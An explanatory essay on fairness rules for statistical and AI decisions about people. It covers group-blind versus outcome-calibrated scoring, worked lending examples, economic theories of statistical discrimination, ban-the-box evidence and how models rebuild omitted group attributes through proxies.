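# Group-blind and outcome-calibrated rules for AI decisions about people

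## Two rules for deciding about people, with a worked example

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or release before trial, and some organisations now use language models for similar work. Discrimination law restricts decisions that depend on protected attributes such as race, sex and age. People who share a protected attribute form a group. A developer who wants a fair system can forbid it to use group membership at all, or require that its predictions match actual outcomes in each group. A system that follows one of these rules can break the other, so who gets a loan may depend on which rule the developer chose.

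### Scores and thresholds

A decision like this usually has two parts. A model uses what the lender knows about an applicant to compute a score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone whose score is at or above it.

The threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, imagine a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If an applicant repays with probability p, the bank's expected profit in dollars is 300p − 700(1 − p). This is zero at p = 0.7, so the bank should lend to applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 70%. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the same kind of cut-off for any yes-or-no decision. For example, if the benefit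 of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a judge should detain defendants whose chance of offending is at least 50%.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, such as repaying a loan. Two groups can have nearly equal base rates even if a given fact in the file, such as a short job history, indicates a different chance of repayment in each.

### Three different demands

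A group-blind rule forbids the decision-maker from using group membership as an input, whatever the effect on accuracy or results. If two files differ only in the protected attribute, they must get the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this anti-classification.

The simplest way to apply the rule is to delete the protected attribute from the file. This leaves proxies, which are permitted fields, such as a postcode or a name, that correlate with the protected attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, treats this as a matter of degree and distinguishes whether a postcode could stand in for race from whether a given model uses it that way. A model that does can restore the deleted attribute's influence, which is called proxy reconstruction.

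Under an outcome-calibrated rule, a given score must mean the same real outcome rate in every group, and the model uses group membership where that requires it. In symbols, for every score r and every group g:

P(repays | score = r, group = g) = r

So among people with a score of 80%, 80% of the A members repay, and so do 80% of the B members. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against reading such a score as a fact about one person. It gives the repayment rate among people with that score but doesn't show which of them will default. They also point out that a score can be calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated within each group, as in the example below.

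*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) gives a practical reason to calibrate scores by group. If a score of 7 means one level of risk for men and another for women, whoever receives the score has an incentive to adjust it for the person's sex. A calibrated score removes that incentive, though the model may have had to use sex to produce it.

A result-equalising rule requires equal selection or error rates across groups. The lender might have to approve the same share of each group, or the same share of those in each group who would repay, which Wattenberg and colleagues call "equal opportunity". Both versions differ from calibration, and when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker who wants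 more equal results should leave the prediction unchanged and use it differently, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. A lender who follows that advice uses group membership in both the score and the threshold, and each use breaks the group-blind rule.

### The lending example

Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. The lender knows only each applicant's group and whether their job history is long or short. Group A has 800 applicants with long histories and 200 with short ones, and group B has 500 of each. In both groups, 90% of people with long histories repay, so they get loans under every rule considered here. The rules differ only in how they treat the 700 applicants with short histories.

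In case 1, borrowers with short credit histories repay at a rate of 60% in group A and 80% in group B. The lender needs a 75% repayment rate to break even if it earns $250 on each repaid loan and loses $750 on each default.

Among short-history applicants, 120 of the 200 in A would repay, as would 400 of the 500 in B. A blind model has to treat these 700 people as one pool, so each gets a score of 520/700, or 74.3%, just short of the threshold. The blind rule approves 800 people from A and 500 from B. The calibrated rule scores short-history applicants at 60% in A and 80% in B, so it approves 800 people from A and all 1,000 from B.

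In A, 84% of people would repay, and in B, 85% would, so the groups are about equally good risks. The blind lender still approves 80% of A and 50% of B. Among the people who would have repaid, it approves 86% in A and 53% in B. Being blind also costs the lender the $25,000 it would have earned on the 500 loans it refuses in B.

Case 2 swaps the two rates, so people with short histories repay at 80% in A and 60% in B, and sets the threshold at 65% (a gain of $350 against a loss of $650). The pool contains 160 + 300 = 460 people who would repay, so the blind score is 460/700, or 65.7%. This is just above the threshold, so the blind rule approves everyone. The calibrated rule approves all 1,000 from A and refuses the 500 in B with short histories.

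The group-blind rule gives group B 500 loans that it would not get under the calibrated rule. The lender loses $25,000 on those loans and makes $30,000 on the 200 short-history loans in group A, so those borrowers in A in effect subsidize the extra borrowers in B. It is less clear whether the extra loans leave group B better off. Of the 500 borrowers, 300 repay, but 200 default and face fees and a damaged credit record. The calibrated rule would prevent those defaults, but it would also turn away the 300 people who would have repaid.

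The table adds a lender who must approve equal shares of each group and otherwise makes as much money as it can.

| People approved | Group-blind | Outcome-calibrated | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (threshold 75%) | 800 A, 500 B | 800 A, 1,000 B | 800 A, 800 B |
| Case 2 (threshold 65%) | 1,000 A, 1,000 B | 1,000 A, 500 B | 1,000 A, 1,000 B |

In Case 1 the three rules produce three different results. To approve 800 applicants in B, the lender has to pick 300 of the 500 with short histories, perhaps by lot, because their files give no basis for distinguishing them. In Case 2 the blind rule and equal approval rates happen to agree at the 65% threshold. At 66%, the blind lender refuses every applicant with a short history, which leaves 800 approvals in A and 500 in B, while the lender bound to equal rates still approves everyone.

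Job history is a weak proxy for group, since 71% of the people with short histories belong to B, compared with 38% of those with long ones. If a stricter developer bans it for that reason, every applicant gets the same score, 84.5% in Case 1 and 81.5% in Case 2, and the lender approves all 2,000 in both cases. The instruction to ignore group is therefore incomplete, because the lender's decisions also depend on which other fields the developer lets the model use.

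### Which way blindness cuts

The blind score for any set of identical files is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many people each group contributes. It is too low for a group that does better than that average and too high for a group that does worse. Whether this affects approvals depends on where the threshold falls. Finding out which groups are scored too low or too high requires outcome data broken down by group, since the wording of the rule doesn't show it. A strictly blind lender may not have that data.

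In real data, a single blind model can make both kinds of error. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 79,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a blind model on the same fields. That model overestimated women's risk of default, as with group B in Case 1, and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, as with group B in Case 2. When they added race and gender, the predictions lined up with actual defaults in every group. They estimate that approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 for Black borrowers, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points.

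These shifts are smaller than those in the invented example, and their size is uncertain because the audit had to infer race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names. The two models were almost equally accurate overall. The chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 66.5% without race and gender and 66.7% with them. A developer who looked only at this measure would conclude that group membership adds almost nothing, and would miss the change in who gets approved.

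The gap is larger in criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and it ignores sex. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who applied the same cut-off to everyone would detain some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk.

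A group-blind rule can leave both groups and the bank worse off. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a case in which both groups contain the same share of good borrowers, but the same value of the observed field suggests a good borrower in one group and a bad one in the other. A bank that is allowed to use group membership lends to half of each group and makes a profit. Under a blind rule, the two signals cancel out, so every applicant's estimated chance of repaying falls below the bank's threshold and nobody gets a loan.

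A developer cannot defend blindness simply as the option that protects the worse-placed group, since in Case 1 it harms that group. This does not make the calibrated rule right, but someone who favours blindness in both cases needs another reason, such as the view that people should not be worse off because of what others in their group do.

### The legal terms, and the same choice for a general model

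US law has a name for the typical fault of each rule. The calibrated rule's fault is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes disparate treatment in employment as intentional discrimination. The calibrated lender does this openly when it gives two people with the same short history different answers. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, prohibits credit-scoring systems from using any protected attribute except age.

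A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. An example is a hiring test that screens out more of one group and has no real connection to the job. The blind lender in Case 1 could face a disparate impact claim where a statute allows it, as US housing law does, but the CFPB rule ended such claims under the agency's own lending regulation.

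A bank makes this choice for one product, with its own lawyers and years of repayment records, while a company that builds a general-purpose language model makes it for every use at once. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Documents like these have to cover both requests to rank job applicants and requests to compare two mortgage files.

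The instruction "ignore race and sex" is a group-blind rule. "Give the most accurate estimate you can" comes close to an outcome-calibrated rule when group membership helps predict the outcome, and "avoid unequal outcomes between groups" is a result-equalising rule. If a developer includes all three in one document, the model is left to choose among them in Case 1. For most requests a general model receives, the developer has no outcome data by group and so cannot tell whether the request resembles Case 1 or Case 2.

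In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) describes the designer's choice as between treating individuals alike and equalising results across groups. This leaves out the calibrated rule, which does neither. His experiments do show how much a model's decisions can differ from its instructions. He had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage, and swapped the gender labels so that both sexes had equally strong files. The models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When he removed the gender field but left the names in, they still picked her 54.1% of the time.

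## The economics of statistical discrimination

The lender in the worked example earns $25,000 more in each case if it uses group membership, although it has no preference between A and B. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person differently because of what their group membership predicts. In taste-based discrimination, by contrast, an employer gives up profit to avoid people it dislikes. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys the theory, most of which is about hiring and pay. The models differ on what causes the gap between groups, and the cause affects whether a ban on using group membership does harm or good.

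### A noisy test

Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered an employer who cannot observe an applicant's quality q and sees only a test score s, which is quality plus random error. Suppose that quality in group g has mean m and variance V, that the error has mean zero and variance N, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The employer's best estimate starts at the group mean and moves part of the way towards the score. The size of that move is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is V, because the error is unrelated to quality, and the variance of the score is V + N. So the fraction is r = V/(V + N), the reliability of the test, and the estimate is

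E[q | s, g] = m + r(s − m) = (1 − r)m + r·s

With a perfect test, r is 1 and knowing an applicant's group adds no information. With a worthless test, r is 0 and the employer's best guess for each applicant is their group's mean, m. In between, knowing the group helps the employer if m or r differs between groups.

In the first case, mean quality is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and the test has a reliability (r) of 0.6 in both. An applicant who scores 70 has an estimated quality of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66 in group A and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62 in group B. The four-point gap is (1 − r) times the difference in means, so a more reliable test narrows it. At a reliability of 0.9, the gap would be one point.

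A group-blind employer pools the two groups, as the blind lender did, and estimates about 65 for both applicants if the groups are equally large and quality has a standard deviation of 10 in each. If employers compete by paying people what they expect them to produce, a rival who uses group membership can hire away the A applicants by offering slightly more. Group-blindness may therefore be expensive for a single firm even if nobody in it is prejudiced.

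Now suppose mean quality is 60 in both groups, but the test is more reliable for A (0.8) than for B (0.4), perhaps because the interviewers share a first language with applicants in A. An applicant who scores 80 gets an estimate of 76 in A and 68 in B, while one who scores 40 gets 44 in A and 52 in B. The average estimate is 60 in both groups, so if pay follows the estimates, average pay is equal too.

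The groups still fare differently when jobs are scarce. Suppose again that quality has a standard deviation of 10 and that the employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 70. About 16% of each group are that good, but the employer hires 13% of A and 6% of B. If the bar is 50, it hires 87% of A and 94% of B. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which the probability that the better-understood group fills every job approaches one as the number of applicants per job increases. In the example with a bar of 70, the estimates are calibrated and the groups are equally good, yet B gets less than half as many of the desirable jobs as A. A developer who aims only for calibration has no reason to look for better information about B.

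Some economists would not call any of this economic discrimination, because workers with the same expected output get the same pay. Whether an accurate generalisation wrongs the person it is applied to is a separate, moral question.

### When the test affects how much people train

Phelps took the quality of each group's workers as given. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, modeled workers as choosing how much to train, and argued that banning employers from using group membership could then raise total output.

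In their model a worker produces a + bX, where a is ability and X is the amount of training. Training costs cX²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, but the test is less reliable for B. An employer who uses a test with reliability r passes on only a fraction r of any extra output to the worker, since the rest of the estimate comes from the group mean. A worker therefore trains until rb = cX, which gives X = rb/c. Because r is lower for group B, its workers train less and end up less productive on average.

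If employers may not use group membership, they have to offer everyone the same pay for the same score, so both groups train equally. Leaving ability aside, net output per worker (output minus training costs) is bX − cX²/2, or (b²/c)(r − r²/2). Suppose b²/c is 100, the groups are equally large, and pay rises linearly with the score. Suppose also that reliability r is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. Without the ban, net output per worker is 49.5 in A and 45.5 in B, an average of 47.5. Under the ban, employers face the average of the two error variances, so the pooled reliability is 0.79 and net output per worker is 47.7.

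The ban produces a gain by moving training from A to B, where the last unit costs less. It also produces a loss, because the pooled reliability is lower than the simple average of the two, so people train less overall. With the reliabilities from the earlier example, 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is larger than the gain, and net output falls from 40.0 to 39.1. In this version of the model, the ban always helps if both reliabilities are above two-thirds.

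These effects are small, and the model leaves out the main loss from blindness in the lending example, which is that a lender with worse information makes worse loans. In the model, a worker produces the same amount whatever the employer thinks of them. The model does show that the profit an employer earns by using group membership, with everyone's qualifications held fixed, can be a poor guide to how much a ban would harm society once people respond to it.

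### Beliefs that make themselves true

Unlike the two earlier models, Kenneth Arrow's 1973 model assumes no initial difference between the groups. Employers can see which group a worker belongs to but have to pay a cost k to find out whether that worker is skilled. A skilled worker produces v and earns w, and an unskilled worker who is found out earns nothing. If employers think that a share π of the group is skilled, competition pushes the wage up until π(v − w) = k, so w = v − k/π.

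Let v be 100 and k be 20. If employers think 80% of group A and 40% of group B are skilled, the skilled wage is 75 for A and 50 for B. Unskilled jobs pay 30, so becoming skilled is worth 45 to someone in A and 20 to someone in B. Suppose the cost of training is below 45 for 80% of each group, and below 20 for 40% of each group. Then 80% of A and 40% of B train, exactly as employers expected. The set-up has a flaw, as Fang and Moro point out. Unskilled workers can earn 30 elsewhere, so none of them should take a skilled job that will end up paying nothing.

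Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, gave the idea a more careful form. Wages are now fixed, and employers decide only who gets the better job. They can't see whether a worker has trained, but they do see a test score, and trained workers tend to score higher. Low expectations then reduce training in four steps:

1. Employers believe that few members of a group have trained.
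2. A given score is then weaker evidence of training, by Bayes' rule, so employers set a higher pass mark for that group.
3. With a high pass mark, even trained workers often fail, so training adds less to their chance of getting the job.
4. Fewer people train, and the employers' belief turns out to be correct.

An invented example shows both a good and a bad outcome. The better job pays $100 more. An employer gains as much by giving it to a trained worker as it loses by giving it to an untrained one, so it wants workers who are at least 50% likely to be trained. On a test marked from 0 to 100, a share 1 − (t/100)² of trained workers and (1 − t/100)² of untrained workers score above t. The cost of training has the same distribution in both groups. It is at most $48 for 60% of people and at most $32 for 20%.

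| | Employers expect 60% to be trained | Employers expect 20% to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 40 | 80 |
| Trained workers who pass | 84% | 36% |
| Untrained workers who pass | 36% | 4% |
| Expected gain from training | $48 | $32 |
| Workers who train | 60% | 20% |

If A is in the first column and B in the second, employers are right about both groups. Their records would show that B workers are less likely to be trained than A workers with the same score. An outcome-calibrated rule fitted to those records would reproduce the two pass marks and keep B in the second column. Yet B's workers and their employers would all prefer the first column, and A would lose nothing if B moved there. No B worker can bring about this move alone, because employers judge each of them partly by how many of the others have trained.

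The groups' interests may conflict in other settings. Fang and Moro describe later work by Moro and Norman in which a firm needs people in both kinds of job and wages depend on how many people work in each. When more members of one group train, members of the other gain less from training, so the better-placed group can lose from equality.

A group-blind rule does well in the table's example. If the groups are equally large, employers who cannot use group membership see a pool in which 40% are trained and set the pass mark at 60. Training is then worth $48 to everyone, so 60% of each group trains, and the pass mark falls to 40 and stays there. With other numbers, both groups could end up in the second column, because blindness guarantees only that they face the same pass mark. The rule also has to be blind in practice, since employers who can tell the groups apart by postcode can go on using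 two pass marks.

Coate and Loury were mainly interested in a result-equalising rule, a quota for the better jobs. A quota may help if it leads employers to discover that B workers respond to opportunity. But an employer may meet it by just lowering B's pass mark, and a very low pass mark also discourages training. At a pass mark of 20, 96% of trained workers pass, but so do 64% of untrained ones, so training is worth only $32, the same as at a pass mark of 80. Coate and Loury proved that a quota can in this way leave employers correctly believing that two equally able groups are unequally productive. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, looked for both outcomes in the laboratory. They easily reproduced the good outcome, but in the bad one participants invested more than the theory predicts.

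### Inaccurate beliefs

Employers can also be wrong about a group. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, distinguish such errors from both dislike and accurate statistical discrimination. In the first Phelps example, suppose the employer thinks B's mean is 40 when it is 50. The employer then estimates 58 instead of 62 for a B applicant who scores 70, and the gap with an A applicant who has the same score is eight points instead of four.

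A researcher who knows the true means and sees the eight-point gap could attribute four points to accurate prediction and would probably attribute the rest to prejudice. Bohren and colleagues show in theory and in an experiment that researchers make this mistake if they don't allow for inaccurate beliefs. In their review of the empirical economics literature from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% of the papers considered such beliefs.

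The distinction matters for the choice of rule because the remedies differ. Better data can correct a wrong belief, and an employer who only wants profit should welcome the correction. Data will not help if the employer dislikes B, or in the bad outcome of the Coate–Loury model, where the belief is already true. A score calibrated on good records for both groups would remove the extra four points in the example. But a firm with a low opinion of B applicants hires few of them and may never collect those records.

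### What happened when employers lost a field

In the Phelps formula, removing a useful field from the file lowers the reliability r and shifts weight from the individual's score to the group mean. If r falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the example with unequal means, the gap between two applicants with the same score grows from four points to seven. US laws known as "ban the box" provide a test of this. They stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on the application form, though employers may still check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have a criminal record.

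Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its ban-the-box law in 2015. The jobs were entry-level, mostly in chain shops and restaurants. Each pair of applications had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, and Agan and Starr randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about convictions, so Agan and Starr could use them as a comparison group to remove changes over time unrelated to the law.

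Employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without. *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, gives callback rates by race at companies that had to remove the question. Before the law, these companies called back 10.7% of Black applicants and 11.5% of white applicants, a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards, they called back 10.4% and 14.8%. White applicants' relative advantage rose from 7% to 43%. White applicants with a conviction gained a lot, while Black applicants without one lost because they could no longer show that their record was clean.

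Employers did not make the best use of the information they could still see. The researchers also varied whether an applicant had a high school diploma or a GED, an equivalency certificate. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but it made no difference to callbacks. Agan and Starr conclude that employers were relying on an exaggerated impression of how much conviction rates differ by race, which looks like inaccurate statistical discrimination.

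Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, studied employment rather than callbacks, using a monthly US household survey, the Current Population Survey, from 2004 to 2014. Cities and states adopted ban-the-box laws at different times, which let Doleac and Hansen compare changes in places with and without one. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a law took effect, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) less likely to have a job. For Hispanic men the drop was 2.3 points, which was only marginally significant. The effects were larger when unemployment was high, when employers can more easily turn away a whole group.

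Doleac and Hansen also cite similar findings on other kinds of employer screening. One study found that bans on credit checks reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 7% to 16%. Another found that Black employment rose when employers required drug tests.

Later work has weakened the employment result. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the coding of the laws. The estimates from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, showed no detectable effect. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain why the results differ between the two surveys. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the data to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They found that the laws lowered employment among young Black men by three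 to four points up to 2014, raised it by two points after that, and had no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang consider it implausible that laws covering so few jobs had so large an effect. They also note that the laws are hard to enforce.

The callback experiment is the stronger evidence, because Agan and Starr controlled everything in the applications, but it covers only one stage of hiring in two places. It is still unclear whether the laws reduced Black employment overall.

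Ban the box is close to the reverse of a group-blind rule, since it hid an informative field, the applicant's criminal record, and left race visible through the applicant's name. A developer who removes a field because it counts against one group could accidentally do the same thing and make that group's position worse if the system still receives names and uses them.

### Learning about people who rarely get hired

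An employer with wrong beliefs about a group it rarely hires can discover the error only if someone hires, or at least interviews, members of that group. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tests what happens when an algorithm selects applicants partly to gain this information. It uses 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science positions at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of those they interviewed were hired.

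The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms that chose the same number of people to interview. The first was a standard supervised model, which learns from past outcomes and picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second picked those with the highest plausible chance. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance for two applicants, but the plausible range is 25% to 35% for one and 10% to 50% for the other. It picks the applicant with the wider range, because that person might turn out to be excellent and the outcome will improve its estimates more. Both algorithms updated their estimates as outcomes came in, but only the second took the value of learning into account when choosing applicants.

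| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those interviewed | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those interviewed who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of the pool. Both algorithms chose much better candidates than the recruiters did, by the company's own standard, but the supervised model cut interviews of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled them. The exploring algorithm had no diversity target. It interviewed more of these applicants because the company had seen fewer people like them, which made its estimates for them less certain. Its hiring yield over this period was five points lower than the supervised model's because it used some interviews to learn. It also selected better candidates than a supervised model with quotas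 for each group.

Li and colleagues also ran versions of their algorithms that could not use race, ethnicity or gender. These still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants for interviews than the recruiters did. Without this information, the exploring algorithm's selections changed mainly by including more Asian and fewer white applicants. So, at least in this company's data, a developer can combine exploration with a group-blind rule.

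The hiring yields are estimates, because nobody knows how the applicants whom recruiters rejected would have done. The researchers inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed. This works only if the recruiters saw nothing important that was missing from the data, which is plausible here because they worked from standardised online forms and never met the applicants. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the researchers could also compare strict recruiters with lenient ones. The stricter recruiters did not end up with better candidates, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting hidden quality. The definition of "quality" is a harder problem, because it means only that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If interviewers undervalue some groups, the algorithms learn to do so too. Job performance data existed for only a small number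 of hires.

The supervised model is close to what a developer would get by asking for the most accurate predictions of outcomes. Its scores may be correct for the kinds of people the company has already hired but poor guesses about everyone else, and its objective does not reward collecting the data that would test those guesses. A developer who wants calibration in every group therefore has to choose whom to interview or lend to partly to collect that data.

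Exploration can't fix every problem these models describe. In the Coate–Loury example, interviewing more B applicants would only confirm that few of them have trained. More people in B would have a reason to train only if they expected a lower pass mark, so an employer would have to change its rule before it saw evidence that more of them had trained.

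## How a model without the group field rebuilds it from other fields

Employers in the Coate–Loury example could get around a ban on using group membership by looking at postcodes. A statistical model without the group field can similarly use other fields in its place, even if nobody planned it.

### The algebra of a missing field

Suppose an outcome y, such as repayment, depends on a permitted field x and a protected attribute a:

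y = k + b·x + c·a + error

Here b is how much y changes with x among people in the same group, and c is the difference between the groups among people with the same x. If x and a are correlated, the best straight-line prediction of a from x has a slope d that is not zero:

a = m + d·x + remainder

A developer who deletes a has to predict y from x alone. Putting the second equation into the first gives

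y = (k + c·m) + (b + c·d)·x + (error + c·remainder)

The remainder is uncorrelated with x, so a model fitted without a gives x a coefficient of b + c·d instead of b. The extra c·d is the deleted attribute's influence, which the model now assigns to x. Economists call this omitted-variable bias, and *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) uses it to explain why machine-learning models rely on proxies.

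The fitting procedure selects the coefficients that predict best, and once a is removed, b + c·d predicts better than b, regardless of anyone's intentions. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that banning one proxy leads the algorithm to use another that correlates slightly less well with the group.

If c is zero, the model has nothing to rebuild, even if x closely tracks the group. In the lending example, people with long job histories repay at 90% in both groups, so a field that revealed their group would not change their scores.

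With several permitted fields, leaving out the group field a shifts each coefficient by its own amount. Together, the shifts add c times the best linear prediction of a from those fields to the model's output, where c is the coefficient on a in the full model. So the blind model is the full model with a predicted group in place of each person's actual group.

That guess can be good even if no single field reveals much. Suppose the groups are equally large and a file contains 25 yes-or-no fields. Each is "yes" for 60% of B and 40% of A, and the fields are unrelated to one another within each group. Guessing a person's group from one field is right 60% of the time. Guessing from the majority of the 25 is right 85% of the time, and with 101 such fields it is right 98% of the time. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two real examples. A name on a résumé can reveal gender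 by itself, while a browsing history reveals it through the combination of sites.

A developer therefore cannot stop a model from rebuilding the group field just by removing the fields that look like proxies for it. Yang and Dobbie studied the New York City pretrial system in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*. They argue that banning every correlate of race is unlikely to work in practice, because nearly all the inputs to pretrial algorithms are correlated with race.

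Showing that a given model has rebuilt a missing field is harder. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that financial fields moved a credit-default model's predictions differently for men and women, although the model had no access to gender or other sensitive attributes. This is weak evidence, since the same pattern would appear if men and women had different credit limits. Language models can also respond to proxies. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the interest rates they suggested varied with the university a borrower had attended.

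### Adding a postcode to the lending example

In Case 2, people with short job histories repay at 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and the lender's threshold is 65%. This example adds a field for where each applicant lives. In both the short-history and long-history pools, 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in North, and everyone else lives in South. Within each group, knowing where an applicant lives does not improve the prediction of repayment.

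| Applicants with short histories | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 20 | 180 |
| From group B | 450 | 50 |
| Would repay | 286 | 174 |
| Blind score | 60.9% | 75.7% |

The algebra gives the same gap. Residence has no effect of its own, so b is 0. Belonging to B lowers the repayment rate by 20 points, so c is −20. The share of B is 95.7% in North and 21.7% in South, so d, the difference between those shares, is 0.74. The coefficient on living in North is then −20 × 0.74, or −14.8 points.

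The blind lender approves all 700 people when it doesn't have the postcode. Adding the postcode makes it refuse everyone in North who has a short history, 450 of B's 500 people and 20 of A's 200. The calibrated rule would refuse all 500 in B and nobody in A. The postcode brings the blind lender close to that result but adds new mistakes about individuals. The lender refuses the 20 people from A in North, who would repay at a rate of 80%, and approves the 50 from B in South, who would repay at a rate of 60%.

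The lender earns $5,000 on short-history loans without the postcode, $24,500 with it, and $30,000 if it can use group membership. The postcode therefore recovers $19,500 of the $25,000 the lender loses by not using group membership, so a lender that wants only profit has a reason to keep looking for similar fields.

The lender has also followed the group-blind rule. If a paired test changed the group label in a file but not the postcode, the decision would stay the same.

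In Case 1, the same postcode helps group B. Short-history applicants there repay at 60% in A and 80% in B, and the threshold is 75%. With postcode, the blind scores are 79.1% in North and 64.3% in South, so the lender approves 450 of B's 500 short-history applicants, all of whom it refused without postcode. If a developer removed proxies to protect B, the lender would refuse those 450 again.

### Fitting with the group field, then removing it

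Deleting the postcode as well would stop the reconstruction, but it could also discard real information about repayment. Suppose that in both groups, short-history applicants in North repay 5 points less often than those in South. The blind model would then predict a difference of 19.8 points between the two areas, 5 from residence and 14.8 from group, and deleting the postcode would remove both parts.

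Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove only the part of a field's weight that comes from its link to group, and so to predict better than a model that drops contentious fields. The developer first fits the model with the group field included, which separates b from c. When scoring people, they give everyone the same value for group, or the same average over groups. The postcode then keeps its coefficient b, without c·d added.

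In the original Case 2, the full model gives applicants with a short history a score of 80% if they are in group A and 60% if they are in group B, wherever they live. Half of all applicants belong to each group, so the average is 70%. A model without the group field gives everyone with a short history that average score, and they all get a loan at a 65% threshold.

The 70% score is too high, however, because the true repayment rate in this pool is 65.7%. The average weighted the two groups equally, as they are among all applicants, but five-sevenths of the applicants with short histories are from B. At a threshold of 65%, the error does no harm because both rates are above the threshold. At a threshold of 68%, where each repaid loan gains $320 and each default loses $680, a lender that used the 70% score would approve all 700 people and lose $16,000 on them.

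Grabowicz, Takatsu and Lafuerza (2019), in *Supervised learning algorithms resilient to discriminatory data perturbations*, deal with this by choosing the mix of groups that makes the averaged predictions most accurate. In Case 2 that mix is five-sevenths B, which gives 65.7%. In the method Ghili and colleagues call "train-then-mask", the developer marks everyone as a member of one group and then adds the same constant to every score, chosen to give the most accurate decisions. If the lender marks everyone as A, short histories score 80% and long ones 90%. At the 68% threshold, subtracting 15 points would correctly change the decision for short histories from approval to refusal, without changing it for long ones.

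This kind of adjustment cannot make the scores right within each group. A score of 65.7% is still too low for A and too high for B, and Ghili and colleagues accept that methods against proxying, including their own, give up calibration. The adjustment makes a system more strictly blind, so it brings the effects of blindness, good or bad. In Case 1 the average is again 70%, below the 75% threshold, so B loses the 450 loans that the postcode had restored.

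Ghili and colleagues defend train-then-mask by comparing people within one group. Two members of B with short histories are equally likely to repay, yet the blind model scores one at 60.9% and the other at 75.7% because they live in different places. Ghili and colleagues call it latent discrimination when a model changes the full model's ranking within a group, and train-then-mask keeps that ranking. Their proof requires that the other fields rank people in the same order in every group, so it would not cover the case from *Protecting the Protected Group* in which the same value indicates a good borrower in one group and a bad one in the other.

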